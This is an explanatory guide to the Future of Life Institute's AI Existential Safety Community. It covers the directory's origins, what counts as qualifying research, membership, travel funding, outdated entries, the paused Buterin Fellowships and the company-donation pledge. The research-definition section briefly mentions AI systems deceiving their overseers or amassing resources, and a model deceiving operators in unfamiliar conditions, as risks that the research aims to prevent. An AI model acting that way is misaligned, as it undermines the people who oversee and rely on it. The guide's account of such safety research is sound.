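# The Future of Life Institute's AI Existential Safety Community: joining it, using it and judging it

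## What the Community is and why FLI set it up

The AI Existential Safety Community is a public directory of professors and other researchers who want to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns on AI risk, runs it and vets applicants before listing them. FLI opened the Community in autumn 2021 together with the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which paid for PhDs and postdoctoral posts (fixed-term research jobs after the PhD). On its *AI Existential Safety Community* page, FLI still tells fellowship applicants to use the directory to find a faculty mentor, but it took no fellowship applications in autumn 2026. On its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, FLI describes this as a pause to reassess the programme and gives no date for a return. The Community is still open to new members.

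FLI dates from 2014. Its chair is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, and its chief executive is Anthony Aguirre. Filan (2025), introducing his podcast interview with Aguirre, calls FLI one of the oldest and most prominent organisations working on existential risk from AI, and mentions its open letter calling for a pause in AI development and its work on the EU's AI Act. Filan helped run FLI's grants in 2021, so this is a friendly description. According to its *Finances* page, FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The Community is much smaller in scale and consists of a list, some travel money and invitations to events.

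FLI's tone has shifted over the years. On its *Grantmaking work* page, FLI still introduces the Community by saying that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research. FLI has since called for a pause, and now writes on the Community's page that companies are developing frontier AI in an "unsafe and unaccountable manner".

### Why a young field needs professors

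The Community is a form of field-building. The *Field-building* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term as influencing existing fields of research or advocacy, or developing new ones, through advocacy, new organisations or funding for people to work in the field. Field-builders try to increase the number of people doing the research rather than do it themselves.

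There is some evidence that this can work. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examines how young fields grew, especially those that philanthropists deliberately supported. The cases range from bioethics and American geriatrics to cryonics and the conservative legal movement. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the main lesson is that people have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often succeed. For an academic field, they include funding workshops, conferences, fellowships and professorships. FLI's 2021 package used much the same methods. But Muehlhauser studied some cases much more deeply than others, and methods that often succeed can still fail in a particular case.

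More recent evidence comes from AI safety itself, where Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people. Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The survey relies on people's own accounts of their careers and includes only those who ended up in the field. The figure also covers field-building of every kind, so it is weak evidence about a directory of academics.

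In universities, a lot of field-building depends on professors. They take on PhD students, hire postdocs, and teach the courses where undergraduates first encounter a subject. They also give a subject standing, so a 23-year-old who wants to spend five years on an odd-sounding question will find it easier if a professor in a good department already works on it.

AI safety has been short of such people because so much of the field developed outside academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. One of those strengths is a supply of senior people. The essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that safety research within the effective altruism movement has too few people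 able to guide and train juniors, and that this shortage is much less severe in academia. A commenter replied that senior researchers won't necessarily have useful advice on how to do safety research, and that most academic students in the area seem to have advisors who don't.

Both points seem right, and together they make a decent case for a directory. A student needs an advisor who is both senior and interested in the problem, and it's hard to tell from a department's website who is interested. Before the Community existed, the closest thing to a directory was a handful of hard-to-find spreadsheets.

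The choice of advisor matters even more because of how universities pay for research. PhD students usually cover tuition and living costs through their advisor's research grants, through teaching or through an outside fellowship, and a professor's grant or a fellowship usually pays a postdoc's salary. Researchers without a fellowship may end up working on whatever their advisor's existing grants cover. Even those with a fellowship need a willing advisor to have somewhere to do the work.

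### From the 2015 grants to the 2021 launch

FLI had funded academic safety research before it set up the Community. In 2015 it used money from Elon Musk to support 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy, which added $1.2 million, called these the first grants explicitly seeking mainstream academic work on the subject. In 2018 FLI made ten more grants in a round restricted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. A professor could use a 2018 grant to pay a student or postdoc, but the call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), capped projects at three years, and a PhD often takes five.

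In spring 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave FLI a large amount of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. Fortune (2021) reported that Shiba Inu's anonymous founder claimed to have given him half of all the coins. Buterin also gave some to COVID relief in India. The size of the gift is reflected in FLI's revenue, which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* profile puts at about $480,000 in 2020 and $549.5 million in 2021. FLI calls the gift unconditional and keeps part of it as an endowment. It also states that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Buterin criticised the organisation in 2026.

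On 3 June 2021 FLI announced a grants programme of $25 million over several years, less than 5% of its revenue that year. The programme covered existential risk in general, with AI as one concern alongside nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the breakdown of international cooperation. It was to fund projects through Shiba Inu Grants and people through Buterin Fellowships.

FLI initially suggested that the fellowships might include summer programmes for high-school students and internships for undergraduates, as well as support for PhD students and postdocs. That autumn, it opened only PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in AI existential safety. The only later addition that FLI mentions in its account of the fellowships is a 2024 PhD scheme in US–China AI governance. So the fellowships went to people at the stage where they most need an advisor.

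The fellowships were public by 23 September 2021, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at UC Berkeley, published its *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) presented the fellowships and the Community in a single item. PhD applications were due on 29 October and postdoctoral ones on 5 November, while professors and early-career researchers could apply to the Community at any time. FLI also recorded a podcast about the programme with Tegmark and two members of the grants team, Andrea Berman and Filan, and invited listeners in the show notes to join the Community.

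FLI says on its grants portal that the Community is meant to strengthen the field by "facilitating interactions between existing researchers and encouraging new talent to enter the field". To encourage new talent, FLI publishes members' research interests and academic contact details, hoping that newcomers will see interesting topics and possible jobs and feel more confident about entering.

The first benefit the portal lists for professors is "Free students & postdocs", by which FLI means that the Buterin Fellowships could fund a faculty member's students and postdocs. The professor got another researcher at no cost, the student got an advisor without depending on the advisor's other grants, and FLI got another university group working on its subject. This arrangement only works while FLI is awarding fellowships.

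Money offered on these terms can also attract people who will rename what they already do. *The role of academia in AI safety*, an essay on the EA Forum, warns that a university given an endowed chair in AGI safety would probably spend the money on whatever its professors were going to do anyway, and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases. The essay considers funding a particular project under a particular professor very different, and a fellowship for one student with one named mentor looks closer to that. FLI already knew about the problem in 2018, when its call for proposals named the practice "fishing for money" and refused to fund proposals that recast an existing research programme to fit the theme. To enforce a rule like that, a funder has to define which research fits.

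### What FLI counts as AI existential safety research

FLI had the core of its definition ready for the 2021 launch. The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is a standalone, one-page version. It is based on the idea of an existential catastrophe, which FLI defines as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential". Human extinction is the obvious example. The definition has two branches.

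In the first branch, researchers analyze the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and which kinds of research could make one less likely. FLI gives two examples. A researcher might list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or argue that an existing list is misguided, so critics of the field's agenda also qualify. Or a researcher might specify concrete properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe much more or less probable, and provide ways to measure them.

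The second branch is technical work that could, if it succeeded, help bring the existential risk from highly impactful AI down to extremely low levels. FLI's examples are:

- interpretability (working out what is going on inside a model) and verification (checking that a system meets a specification), to the extent that they help researchers analyse whether the system could cause an existential catastrophe in situations unlike those it has met before;
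- giving AI systems objectives that don't reward dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving human overseers or amassing resources;
- mathematical formalisms for analysing advanced AI, to the extent that the analysis helps to predict or prevent existential catastrophes;
- protecting the integrity of advanced AI against cyberattack;
- solving problems that first-branch research has identified as important, or building benchmarks that make them easier to work on.

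The phrase "to the extent that" means a researcher's work has to bear on whether a system could cause an existential catastrophe, so working on interpretability isn't enough by itself to qualify.

FLI also doesn't automatically count work on preventing non-existential harms or on making AI systems more competent in general. Either kind can still qualify if it belongs to a "coherent plan" for generalising the work and applying it to existential risk. On the fellowship page, FLI describes preventing non-existential harms as valuable but "simply outside the scope of this fellowship".

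For example, studying a language model's internals clearly falls under the second branch if the aim is to predict whether the model would start deceiving its operators when it runs in conditions its training never covered and has enough power for the deception to end in catastrophe. Using the same tools to find out why a bank's model turns down certain loan applicants would be useful, but it would not automatically count.

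FLI gives collision avoidance in self-driving cars as an example of work outside the definition. Car crashes kill people but don't threaten humanity's future. Work on cars can still qualify, however. A group would seem to have a coherent plan if it developed a method for proving that a learned controller never enters a forbidden state, tested the method on cars, and explained how it would extend to much more general systems.

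A better generative model, such as one that produces more convincing text or images, falls under the other exclusion because it makes AI more capable. An exception seems harder to justify here. A team could argue that it needs the model to generate rare and dangerous test situations for other AI systems. It would presumably also have to explain why the gain in safety outweighs the advance in capabilities, though FLI doesn't say so explicitly.

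The weak spot is the word "coherent", because FLI offers no test for it. The reviewer has to decide, and most competent researchers can write a paragraph connecting their work to existential risk. FLI's list of results from the PhD fellowships suggests that it reads the word fairly loosely. The list includes papers on attacking language models to expose their flaws and on the limits of training them with human feedback, which are easy to connect to existential risk. It also includes work on language models' political biases and on how content moderation differs between countries, from the lab of Zhijing Jin, a former fellow who is now a professor at Toronto. These topics may be connected to existential risk too, but the connection isn't obvious from the titles.

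Another borderline case is "s-risks", futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale, which some researchers worry about most. In 2021 someone asked Filan whether these would count for the fellowships. He supposed that an s-risk would count if it also drastically curtailed humanity's potential, but not if humanity somehow chose to suffer massively while keeping the ability to do plenty of other things. His reply was informal and shouldn't be read as FLI policy, but it follows from the wording of the definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) similarly treats s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, with a possible exception for anyone who thinks humanity could reach its full potential in a future that also contained vast suffering.

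FLI wrote all this for the fellowships. Neither the Community's page nor the grants portal applies the definition to membership, and the portal opens with a much broader question, whether you are an AI researcher interested in ensuring that AGI, if anyone ever develops it, is safe and beneficial. Many people who work on collision avoidance could honestly answer yes. The definition is a good guide to what FLI means by "AI existential safety", but reviewers may not hold prospective members to its wording.

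## Who can join, how to apply and what members get

Professors and other AI researchers can apply to join the Community, and anyone who wins a Buterin Fellowship becomes a member automatically. FLI isn't currently taking fellowship applications, so newcomers have to apply for membership directly.

FLI invites professors who are "interested in free funding for grad students or postdocs" working on AI existential safety, and researchers who already work on it themselves. Taken literally, this lets professors join without doing such work, as long as they want to host it. FLI may not apply the distinction that strictly, but a looser requirement for professors makes sense for a directory meant to supply mentors.

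### The application and the profile

People apply through FLI's grants portal. On the portal's *AI Existential Safety Membership Community* page, FLI describes review as rolling but also says it happens three times a year. If the reviews are evenly spaced, someone who just misses one will wait about four months for the next. FLI publishes a profile of everyone it accepts, so joining won't suit people who want to keep their interest in the subject private.

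In each profile, the person explains why they care about AI existential safety and gives at least one example of their relevant research interests. FLI's prompt for the second answer begins with "Please give", which sounds like wording from a form, so applicants should probably have both answers ready before they start.

The answers differ a lot, including on whether the danger is close. Kaylene Stocking, a UC Berkeley researcher, writes in her FLI profile that she isn't sure existential risk from AI will be a problem in her lifetime "or even several lifetimes from now". She works on it anyway because nobody knows how fast AGI is approaching, and because the problem suits her skills better than other existential risks. Her research example is enabling AI systems to reason with explicit hypotheses about cause and effect, which should make their decisions easier for people to audit.

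Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, goes further, saying in her FLI profile that she is "highly skeptical" that anyone can extrapolate from current progress to general AI anytime soon. She worries about side effects, which she thinks could be catastrophic for society even when the AI is a capable but narrow tool. Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at Louisville, by contrast, writes in his profile that he has dedicated his life to making advanced AI safe, then goes through his fellowships, funders, hundreds of papers and more than 100 public talks.

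An applicant doesn't need a CV like that. Dezhi Luo's FLI profile is five sentences long, and most of it explains why understanding consciousness and agency better would help researchers evaluate risky AI systems.

### Published criteria and what to infer from the members

Under FLI's published criteria, applicants should be AI researchers who want AGI to be safe or already work on making it so, and they have to accept a public profile. FLI states no required degree, job title or minimum number of publications. In the 2021 launch notice, Gilgallon described a programme with no geographic limits on applicants or host universities. The reference to host universities suggests that he mainly meant the fellowships.

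The application form doesn't seem to be public, and neither does any scoring rule or acceptance rate. So nobody outside FLI can say how hard it is to get in, and the best available evidence is the list of members.

That list suggests that applicants need neither a doctorate nor a university job. Its AI researchers include Aashiq Muhamed, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. Adrià Garriga Alonso works at FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit. The faculty section is also broader than its name and includes Fazl Barez, a senior researcher at Oxford, and Michael Hippke, a lecturer at an observatory in Germany.

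As Stocking and Dragan show, applicants evidently don't have to believe that AGI is near. Their research also doesn't have to match FLI's fellowship definition exactly. The first example in Samuel Albanie's FLI profile is how to make large models as helpful as possible to users through written prompts, which is close to the general capability work that the definition excludes by default. His second example, whether models can learn strategies of manipulation, fits much more easily and may have been enough.

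All of this comes from successful applications. FLI may have turned down people with very similar answers.

### What members get

Every member gets a directory entry and invitations to workshops and networking events, and can apply for travel money. FLI also mentions meetings and an online community. Its descriptions of the benefits don't include dates for the events or details of the online community, so it's hard to tell in advance how useful either would be.

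Members can also propose guest posts for FLI's website. The Community's page shows two, one from August 2024 on whether AI agents can learn to be good and one from February 2025 on AI in education. Unless many more appear elsewhere, members rarely write them.

Only faculty members can have their students and postdocs funded through the Buterin Fellowships. In November 2026 FLI still gave professors this as the reason to join, although fellowship applications were paused. For now, professors and PhD students who join get the same practical benefits, except that professors are also listed in the section where prospective fellows look for mentors.

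### Travel money

The travel scheme is the only benefit for which FLI has published detailed rules. In 2025, existing members could apply for up to $3,000 a year to visit other members or to attend a conference or event focused on AI existential safety. FLI asked them to apply only if they had no other travel funding.

FLI reviewed travel requests at the end of each month and promised an answer within a week. It would turn down a suitable trip only to keep the grants varied, for example if too many members wanted to go to the same event, so it was better to ask early. A non-member might wait four months for a membership review and then about five weeks for a travel decision, so it was sensible to apply for membership half a year before a conference.

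FLI reimbursed the lowest-priced sensible economy fare, reasonable lodging and up to $75 a day for meals. It didn't pay for alcohol, travel insurance, change fees, excess baggage or a companion's costs. It also didn't pay for a restaurant meal if the event's organisers had already provided a meal.

Suppose a PhD student in Bristol flew to Berkeley for five nights, to attend a safety workshop and visit a faculty member's group. With made-up but plausible prices, the claim might have looked like this:

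| Item | Cost | FLI pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Economy return flight | $850 | $850 |
| Five nights' lodging at $180 | $900 | $900 |
| Meals on five days at $50 | $250 | $250 |
| Meals on the sixth day, including $15 of wine | $95 | $75 |
| Travel insurance | $40 | $0 |
| Total | $2,135 | $2,075 |

On the sixth day the student spent $80 on food, $5 over the daily limit, and FLI wouldn't have paid for the wine. The student would have had $925 left for the rest of the year, perhaps enough for a short trip within Europe. The rules don't mention conference fees or local transport, so the student would have been wise to ask about those before booking.

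After the trip, the student had to send an invoice and every itemised receipt in a single PDF. A credit card statement didn't count as a receipt. Members normally paid first and claimed the money back later, but FLI invited anyone who would struggle with that to get in touch. The student also had to upload a very brief report, along with anything the trip had produced, such as slides from a talk. Anyone who didn't submit the report lost access to future travel support.

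It isn't clear whether the scheme ran in 2026. The 2025 call covered applications up to 31 December, and there seems to be no public call for 2026 with its own dates and limits. FLI was still advertising travel support to members in October 2026, so the scheme may have continued under the same rules. A member should get written confirmation before spending anything.

### Who is in the directory

In November 2026 FLI listed 64 faculty members. Going by their affiliations in the directory, 36 work in the United States, 11 in the UK, six in Canada, four in Australia and two in Germany. Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland have one each. None works at a university in Asia, Africa or Latin America, although the AI researcher section includes people at the University of Hong Kong and the National Institute of Technology Karnataka in India.

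The faculty members are also concentrated in a few universities. Carnegie Mellon and Oxford have four each, and Berkeley, Cambridge and Toronto have three each, which makes 17 of the 64.

There are 28 assistant professors, nine associate professors and 20 full professors, counting research professors at the matching rank. The other seven are Barez, Hippke, a visiting professor, the leader of a research group and three people with no title in the directory. Assistant professors are early in their faculty careers, and many are still building a group, which can help a student looking for a place.

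Computer science and machine learning clearly dominate, though an exact count by discipline isn't possible because most entries give a rank and a university but no department. The exceptions include Michele Neitz at the University of San Francisco's law school, Federico Faroldi, a professor of ethics, law and AI at Pavia, and Karina Vold, a philosopher at Toronto. In her FLI profile, Vold describes a chapter she co-wrote to give sceptical academics the reasons for thinking that AI poses an existential risk. A student with a background in philosophy or law can therefore find someone, but has very little choice.

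FLI's directory listed 34 faculty members in April 2024 and 64 in November 2026, including all of the original 34. The US share stayed at 56%. The 2024 directory also listed 50 AI researchers, including Barez, who joined the faculty section after September 2026, when it had 63 names.

It would be surprising if none of the original 34 had changed jobs in two and a half years, and several have.

### Out-of-date entries

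Six faculty entries that looked doubtful all turned out to be wrong or incomplete when compared with other pages about the same people:

- David Krueger is an assistant professor at Cambridge in Krueger's FLI profile. He now works at the Université de Montréal, as Mila's *David Scott Krueger* page confirms. Mila is the Quebec AI institute where he is also a member.
- Samuel Albanie also appears under Cambridge. He has left for Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *Samuel Albanie* page. MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.
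- Samuel Bowman is an assistant professor at New York University who is open to co-advising students, according to Bowman's FLI profile. On his own site, Bowman describes himself as an associate professor on long-term leave who works at Anthropic. On an older university page, Bowman adds that he is "not accepting new students".
- Anca Dragan does hold the Berkeley post that FLI gives. But she is on leave to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to her biography on Underline's *Anca Dragan* page, part of a site that hosts conference talks.
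- Jacob Steinhardt is still at Berkeley, but as an associate professor rather than an assistant professor. He also runs Transluce, an organisation he co-founded, as the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* page records.
- Vincent Fortuin still leads the Helmholtz AI group in Munich that FLI mentions. FLI leaves out his full professorship at the University of Technology Nuremberg, which appears on UTN's *Prof. Dr. Vincent Fortuin* page.

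These six show that FLI can leave an entry unchanged after a member moves to another country or leaves academia. They are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate for the other 58. The count of 28 assistant professors is probably also too high because of outdated entries. Half of the 28 were already in the directory in April 2024, and at least Bowman and Steinhardt have higher ranks now.

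The research interests can be old too. Krueger's profile describes large models as apparently not "agentic" and leaves open whether they will develop forms of agency. The profiles are undated, so a reader has to guess their age from remarks like this. Dragan's scepticism about general AI may also be several years old.

The mistakes about people's jobs matter most to students. Someone who chose Cambridge for its three listed faculty members would find only Adrian Weller still there. Someone hoping to work with Bowman could spend a week applying to a group that isn't taking students. Before writing to anyone, it's worth checking their own website to see where they work now, whether they are on leave and whether they are recruiting.

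The errors can also hide good options. Students who search the directory for advisors in Montreal will miss Krueger, and those who search for Nuremberg will miss Fortuin. It can help to pick people by research interest first, then look up where they work.

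## Finding a mentor and funding a PhD or postdoc

Nobody can currently apply for a Buterin Fellowship. FLI has paused new applications for all its fellowships, including the one in US–China AI governance, according to its *Fellowships* page. It says it wants to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, but gives no other reason and no timeline. The notice is undated, but FLI presumably posted it after 5 January 2026, when postdoctoral applications closed. The notice doesn't mention people who already hold a fellowship.

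FLI advises prospective applicants to "plan accordingly", which in practice means planning to use other funding. In the last round, PhD applications closed in November 2025 and FLI promised offers by the end of March 2026. If applications reopened in autumn 2027 on the same calendar, new fellows would probably start in autumn 2028. Students who begin a PhD with other funding before then might still be eligible, because past rounds also accepted current PhD students who had no other way to fund work on AI existential safety.

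### Approaching a mentor

Students can still use the directory to find an advisor. Before the pause, they could approach a professor with the prospect of five years of outside funding, but now most have to ask the professor for money as well as supervision.

A first email should ask whether the professor is taking students for the intended start year and how they would be funded. The professor's website may already answer the first question.

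FLI's old application requirements are a decent guide to what else to include. The grant-search site Granted AI reproduces the last PhD call in its *FLI AI Safety Grants* listing. FLI wanted a research statement of up to three pages that explained why the applicant cared about AI existential safety, gave a technical specification of the research and discussed why it would reduce the risk. Few professors will read three pages from a stranger, so a paragraph covering the same points, with a reference to one of the professor's recent papers and a CV attached, is probably about right. It's much easier to respond to a student who asks whether a method for detecting deception in small models still works after further training than to one who writes "I'd like to work on alignment".

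Professors have a reason to sound keen, especially if the student might bring a fellowship, since almost any group can use an extra researcher it doesn't have to pay. It helps to ask about specific situations, such as what would happen if the first year produced no paper, or whether the student could drop a project that the advisor's grant pays for. These questions matter most to someone with an exploratory project, which may not produce anything publishable for a long time. The group's current and former students can say how such cases have gone.

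Many US departments admit PhD students by committee, so even an enthusiastic professor may be unable to promise a place. In the UK, applicants often need a supervisor's agreement first. Many US deadlines fall in December, so someone who first opens the directory in December 2026 may not be able to start until 2028.

Many suitable advisors aren't in the directory, but a student may have to approach them differently. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Community members have already explained in public why they care about existential risk, but with anyone else it's safer to start with the technical problem and bring up human extinction later.

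### Other sources of money

The most similar fellowship still open is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which no longer pays living costs. Students can apply until 20 December 2026, and the foundation aims to announce its decisions by the end of January. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences, travel and computing, and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, plus small equipment grants. The $7,600 is less than a fifth of the Buterin PhD stipend. In the fellowship's first round, which closed in October 2024, the foundation offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses and also covered tuition. Students starting in 2027 therefore have two fewer dedicated sources of a PhD stipend.

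The application requires only a CV, a two-page proposal and answers to a few short questions. Applicants can be anywhere in the world, but they must already be enrolled in a PhD or plan to start one in 2027. The foundation covers a narrower subject than FLI does. It wants research on problems between several agents, typically AI systems with different objectives, and generally won't consider work on aligning one AI with one human, which rules out much ordinary alignment research. Fellowships last a year, and fellows can apply to extend them if they stay on the subject and the foundation still has the money.

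The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, or about 6%, in its last round, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Fewer people may apply now that there's no stipend. The fellowship accepts people who have other funding, so it works best as an addition to a PhD place that a department or advisor already pays for.

Company fellowships that aren't specific to safety are another option. On 12 November, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced $13 million for 148 researchers, an average of about $88,000 each, so the 2026 round is over. *Applications Open* (Preotiuc, 2025) gives 14 December as the deadline for the last known round of Bloomberg's data science PhD fellowship. If Bloomberg keeps to the same calendar, this year's deadline is very close, and anyone interested should check straight away.

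There are also short fellowships in safety research. They don't pay for a degree, but they can provide a mentor, a first paper and someone to write a reference:

- MATS ran a ten-week programme from 28 September to 4 December 2026, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and housing, meals and travel. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, it is moving to three rounds a year, so another should come fairly soon.
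- Anthropic has had more than 200 people in its Fellows programme since early 2025, and says over 65% of them have published work from it.
- OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

These programmes bring students close to the companies that FLI wanted its own fellows to avoid. Anthropic and OpenAI run two of them, and MATS's mentors include staff from both companies and from Google DeepMind. An ordinary PhD place funded by a department, a public grant or teaching may be the best remaining option for someone who wants to stay independent of company money.

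### What the Buterin Fellowships paid

PhD fellows at universities in the US, UK or Canada got a $40,000 annual stipend for five years, with a possible extension, and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. FLI also repaid shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes, whether or not they won a fellowship. Postdocs in those countries got $80,000 a year and a $10,000 research fund, according to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. Their funding lasted three years, renewed annually if their progress reports were satisfactory, according to ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. FLI adjusted stipends in other countries to local conditions.

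It's hard to work out what a PhD fellowship cost because descriptions of the terms differ. FLI lists tuition and fees separately from the $40,000 stipend. But Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* notice lists tuition, fees and the stipend together, followed by "up to $40,000", so the limit could apply to the stipend alone or to all three. FLI used the same ambiguous sentence in its 2023 call, which an account named mmfli posted on the EA Forum. In that post, FLI also promised fellows "applicable tuition and fees, as well as a stipend", which suggests that the limit applied only to the stipend.

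FLI's current pages describe the research fund as "a $10,000 fund" but don't specify whether fellows got it once or every year. In 2021, the Center for Human-Compatible AI described it as $10,000 a year, and the 2023 wording, which puts the fund under "annual funding", fits that. The table shows the total under each reading, assuming for illustration that tuition and fees cost $30,000 a year.

| Fellowship | Research fund paid once | Research fund paid yearly |
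|---|---:|---:|
| PhD, five years, tuition within the $40,000 | $210,000 | $250,000 |
| PhD, five years, tuition on top | $360,000 | $400,000 |
| Postdoc, three years | $250,000 | $270,000 |

The $400,000 figure for a PhD looks most likely at a university with that level of tuition. Tuition would be lower at many universities and much higher at some private American ones. The postdoc figures leave out benefits and overheads, which universities often charge to the funder.

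Applicants for the PhD fellowship sent in a CV and research statement and named up to three referees, and FLI interviewed a shortlist. Current PhD students also had to explain why their existing funding didn't allow them to work on AI existential safety. Fellows were expected to attend annual workshops and had to send FLI a progress report of about one page each summer.

### How the mentor rule worked

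FLI would fund a PhD student only if the student's advisor confirmed their support for the student's AI existential safety research. If a student had several advisors, all of them had to confirm. A student who changed advisors needed confirmation from the new one to keep the money.

FLI made an exception for first-year students, because some departments have them rotate through several groups before choosing an advisor. These students needed only one professor willing to give the confirmation, which FLI called an "existence proof". If a student rotated through three groups and only one of the professors would support the research, FLI would fund the first year, but the student would have a problem if they then joined one of the other groups.

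Postdoc applicants needed a mentor before the January deadline, whereas PhD applicants could apply in November without yet having a university place. The mentor, typically a professor at the host institution, had to commit in writing to support the postdoc's research if the applicant won, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute* listing. In its 2023 call, FLI specified that this support included making sure the fellow had office space and was welcomed into the local research community.

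A university's internal deadline could be even earlier. In the last round, the postdoctoral deadline was 5 January 2026, but the University at Albany's notice, *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, set an internal deadline of 19 December. Applicants there needed to find a mentor before Christmas.

These rules explain why FLI launched the directory and the fellowships together. An applicant needed a professor's signature, and the directory listed professors who had publicly said they cared about the subject. The PhD call didn't require the advisor to be a Community member, so a student with a willing advisor outside the Community didn't need the directory. In 2023 FLI also invited shortlisted PhD applicants to an information session about research groups that might suit them. In the last round FLI no longer listed this session among the benefits, so the directory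 became its main public help with finding a mentor.

The rule was weak because an advisor could easily promise support to get a student they didn't have to fund. The one-page yearly report gave FLI some check on the student's work, but it couldn't show much about how the advisor behaved. Still, it would be hard to drop the rule, because a fellow whose advisor objected to the topic would probably have to change topics or advisors.

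### The company pledge

In the last round, FLI also required every new technical fellow to confirm that they were aware of its view that moving from the fellowship to certain AI companies is "a net negative for humanity", even for someone who joins a safety team. Fellows didn't have to say they agreed. The view applies to companies that are racing to build AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI) and are "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". FLI gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples.

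Fellows agreed that if they took a job at any such company within two years of finishing the fellowship, they would donate half of their gross pay each month, including any bonuses or stock options. The money would go to a charity acceptable to both the fellow and FLI.

Suppose a former fellow joins OpenAI on a salary of $300,000, or $25,000 a month before tax. The fellow has to donate half of that, which is $12,500 a month or $150,000 a year. If the job also comes with a $50,000 bonus and $200,000 in stock options, the yearly donation rises to $275,000. Employees often can't sell or transfer their options, and FLI doesn't explain how a fellow would donate half of them.

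Tax makes a big difference because the pledge is based on gross pay. On the $300,000 salary alone, with an assumed flat tax rate of 35%, the fellow would keep $97,500 a year if the whole donation was tax-deductible and $45,000 if none of it was.

It's also unclear how long the donations last. The pledge applies if a fellow joins a listed company within two years of finishing the fellowship, but FLI sets no end date for the giving. Someone who finished in June 2027 would owe nothing if they joined in July 2029, but joining in May 2029 would trigger the pledge. If the obligation ended with the two-year period, they would donate for about a month and pay roughly $12,500. If it lasted as long as the job, five years there would cost them $750,000. The wording fits the longer obligation better.

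The word "completing" is also ambiguous. The pledge might not apply to a student who left a PhD halfway through to join one of the companies, since they never completed the fellowship, although FLI surely had this case in mind. Summer internships during the PhD raise the same question. FLI also doesn't say who decides whether an unnamed company qualifies, how it would check a former fellow's pay, or what it would do if someone stopped donating. Anyone offered a fellowship with this condition in a future round should ask for answers in writing before accepting.

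FLI probably introduced the pledge after the 2023 round. mmfli's post about that round doesn't mention it, but the post was only a summary and may have left it out. Granted AI reproduces the pledge in full from the call that closed in November 2025.

FLI's stated aim is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". The concern is reasonable, because a PhD student who hopes to work at OpenAI in two years has a reason not to publish a paper showing that OpenAI's safety methods don't work. The pledge weakens that incentive by making the job less lucrative, but doesn't remove it. Half of a $300,000 salary is still nearly four times the PhD stipend, and a fellow who already planned to give away much of their income might not mind much.

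FLI's claim that the move itself does harm is harder to defend as a general rule. Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the pledge, but one objection is fairly obvious. Staff at the listed companies decide which safety measures go into some of the most capable models. Someone who thinks good safety researchers can improve those decisions will see the pledge as leaving the jobs to people who care less. FLI could reply that safety teams make the companies look more responsible than they are and help them keep racing. Which side is right depends on the company and the job, but the pledge treats every job at these companies alike.

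The pledge may also put off good applicants. A 23-year-old who started a five-year fellowship would be bound until 30, and few people know at 23 where they'll want to work by then. Those with debts or a family to support have the most to lose. But FLI may not mind losing applicants who are set on a company career. It isn't possible to tell how many people the pledge deterred without published application numbers from before and after the change.

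If the pledge is mainly meant to prevent conflicts of interest, FLI has applied it unevenly. FLI offers governance students the same stipend and research fund, but there is no pledge on its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page. An AI policy student who hopes to join a company's policy team has much the same conflict as a technical researcher.

FLI also doesn't keep company employees out of the Community. It lists Alex Turner under Google DeepMind, and it presents Bowman, Dragan and Albanie as possible mentors despite their company jobs. A fellow could have found a mentor in the directory and then had to give up half their pay to join that mentor's company.

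## Has it helped build the field?

There doesn't seem to be any independent evaluation of the Community or any survey of its members. FLI writes in its notice about the pause that its fellows have made "a deep and lasting impact", but gives no figures. The remaining evidence is one member's appraisal, FLI's lists of fellows, and the pages where fellows and their employers describe their work.

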